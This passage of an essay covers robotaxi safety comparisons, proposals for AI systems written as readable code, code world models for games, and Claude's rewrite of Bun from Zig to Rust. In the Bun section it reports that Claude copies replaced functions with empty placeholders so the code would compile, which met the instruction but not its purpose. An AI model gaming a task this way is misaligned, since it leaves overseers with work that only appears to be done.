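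More miles would shrink this uncertainty but wouldn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo combines cameras with radar, laser sensors and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. They also drive under different conditions. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. because Tesla is still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (Understanding Robots) points out that Tesla's robotaxis in California still have safety drivers, and a car's record with a safety driver may not predict its record without one.

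Location alone can change a crash rate substantially. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. Waymo's architecture can't explain these differences between cities.

The comparison with human drivers also has problems. The human-driven cars include old ones, and critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the figures mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of the 270 million miles were driven by versions that no longer exist. Waymo's remote staff also help cars in difficulty, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the software.

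A company would have to fit identical cars with the same sensors, train both kinds of system on the same data and randomly assign trips to the two systems to isolate the effect of the architecture. Injury crashes are rare, so each group of cars would have to drive many millions of miles.

Average crash rates also omit failures that happen not to hurt anyone. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to try to fix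 the problem after similar incidents.

These incidents are hard for a safety layer to prevent. A closed lane may be physically clear, so a path along it can pass a collision test, and a rule against entering closed lanes works only if another part of the system detects the closure. In another case, a written rule might have helped more. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a Waymo that stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to, then moved forward when passing vehicles hid the officer, and was in a collision. A designer could require the car to stay stopped until somebody waves it on, but the rule would also have to cover what the car does if the officer leaves.

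### AI systems written as plain code

Segerie and Gédéon think readable systems have fallen behind partly because people program slowly. They propose that language models write AI systems as ordinary code, which would be one way to automate design, as Flint hoped. Each improvement would be a *pull request*, a proposed change to the program that reviewers can read and test before accepting or rejecting it. Where plain code can't do a job, the system could use a small neural network trained only for that job.

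They offer several precedents besides Stockfish. IBM's Watson, which took roughly 100 person-years to build, beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In a more recent project called Eureka, a language model wrote reward functions, which are short programs that score a robot's behaviour during training. These worked better than the ones experts had written. Eureka is a weaker precedent than it looks, because a reward function only defines success, and the controller that learns to earn the reward is still a neural network.

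Segerie and Gédéon say the main uncertainty is whether a system made of plain code and small networks could ever beat AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, or even GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They don't think the Bitter Lesson rules this out, since their method would also use a lot of computation to search for better code.

To test the idea, they built a recogniser for one category of flower picture. They divided the flower into a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head into petals and a central disk. Small networks learned to recognise the parts from pieces cut out of pictures, and tiny networks combined their results. The table gives the accuracy they reported.

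| Component | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flower head, from petals and disk | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Whole flower, from head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76% |
| One ordinary network, for comparison | 1,000 | 92% |

Half the test pictures showed the flower, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The composed system misclassified 24% of the pictures and the single network 8%, although the composed system had more parameters in total. Some of the extra errors may come from the interfaces between parts, because a part that passes on only its own result discards all the other information in the picture.

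The composed system did have the advantages its builders wanted. For one picture, they could see that the petal detector was right and the disk detector wrong, so they knew which part to repair. They also replaced the petal detector with another one, trained from a different starting point on slightly different data, and accuracy did not noticeably drop. The other parts evidently relied only on the detector's ability to detect petals. In an end-to-end network, a replacement layer would usually have to learn the specific encoding used by the layers around it.

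The experiment covered only one category of flower, so it is a very small test. The parts were still learned. Segerie and Gédéon had hoped to use language models to sort the training pieces, but the models were too unreliable, so people sorted them by hand. The experiment shows that this kind of assembly is possible, but in this case it substantially reduced accuracy.

### World models written by language models

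Language models have since become much better at programming, and researchers have had them write complete models of small worlds. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on ten games, four of them invented for the experiment. For each game, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules, along with records of five matches between players who moved at random. It then wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out what each move does and keeps the score.

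Software turned the five records into tests that each check whether the program predicts what happened after a move. Whenever a test failed, the error message went back to Gemini, which revised the program. To play a game, a standard search method tried 1,000 continuations before each move, concentrating on moves that had gone well. If the program is correct, the moves are guaranteed to get closer to the best possible as the search gets more time.

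The opponent was Gemini itself, choosing its moves directly. In the five games with nothing hidden, such as Connect Four and a new variant of chess, the written models were accurate. Search using these models beat Gemini every time and did about as well as the same search using the real game's code. The other five games hide something, such as an opponent's cards, so Gemini also had to write code that guesses what is hidden.

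| Game with hidden information | Effects of moves predicted correctly in tests | Average calls to the language model | Result against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 23 | Better or equal |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 4 | Better or equal |
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 6 | Better or equal |
| Hand of war (new) | 98.1% | 144 | Worse |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 500 | Better or equal |

Gin rummy was the hardest game to write as a program because its scoring has many steps, and the program was still wrong about a quarter of the time when it reached the limit of 500 calls. The program was competitive only because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

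These results show that a language model can play better by writing out a game's rules than by picking moves itself. They don't show that written models match networks trained specifically on these games. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge that such networks can play very well, but didn't test against one. Gemini also received the rules in words, so its task was mostly to translate them.

A world model written as code can pass its tests and still lose games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but found that accuracy on random games doesn't show that a model is good enough to play with. Suppose a rule applies to one move in 10,000, and the five recorded games contain 200 moves. The chance that the rule never appears is about 98%, and a model without it will still be right 99.99% of the time in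 random play. But a strong opponent may steer the game towards the situation that the model gets wrong. Reading the code has an advantage over testing under this distribution shift, because somebody who knows the rules could notice that one is missing.

Later projects extend the idea. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller language models to write such programs. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a mixed design for visual worlds, in which a coding agent tracks where things are and how they move, and a video model turns this information into pictures. People could read the positions and movements in the code, but not what the video model has learned about how a wet street should look.

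### Half a million lines in 11 days

In 2024, Segerie and Gédéon could only hope that AI would write very large programs, but in May 2026 it did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, supervised up to 64 copies at a time. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computation at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

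The new version is in everyday use. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and found signs that it runs on the new version. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the new version fixes, and 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since repaired.

This removes one obstacle to designed AI systems, the labour of writing them. Watson's 100 person-years would no longer be a serious barrier if somebody knew what to write. But Claude had a complete, working program to translate, and the finished version had to pass a test suite with more than a million checks. No readable program of comparable ability exists for recognising a flower or judging when a construction zone has closed a lane, so there is nothing to translate. Developers can use thousands of labelled pictures to find a program's errors, but still not know what readable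 rule would fix them.

AI systems can also find solutions that nobody knew, as AlphaDev's sorting routines demonstrate. Those routines are short enough to read, but an AI system that searches for code with a high score might end up with millions of lines of special cases, which would be little easier to understand than a network's weights.

### Whether people can review code at this scale

At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of the new version of Bun a minute. More than 200 people, each reading a line every ten seconds without a break, would have been needed to keep up. The final change added just over a million lines, which one full-time reader would need about 16 months to read once at that speed.

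Sumner therefore had at least two other copies of Claude review each piece of code instead. They saw only the change, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were asked only to find faults. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read much of the code alongside the original. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting individual lines. For example, when the copies of Claude had to make every part of the program compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. That met the instruction as written but not its purpose, so Sumner changed the rules.

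One of the 19 faults shows that careful reading may not help much. The old program had a line that added a file to a list and checked the result. The new line looks almost the same, but Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, and the instruction to add the file was removed with it. As a result, the program failed for some users even though it worked for its developers.

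A designed general AI could be much larger than Bun. Segerie and Gédéon suggest an upper limit by supposing that a person learns one new concept every minute for 20 years, or about 10 million concepts. At ten lines per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, about the size they give for Apple's Mac operating system. One person would need roughly 140 years to read it. A thousand people could read it in less than two months if each could judge one part separately from the rest, but they might all miss faults that arise only when parts interact.

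Bun's Rust version closely follows the Zig original, so maintainers who knew the old code could already find their way around the new. Those thousand readers would be reviewing a system that AI had designed from scratch, so they would have to learn what each part was for, probably from explanations that AI had also written, and check that those explanations were true.
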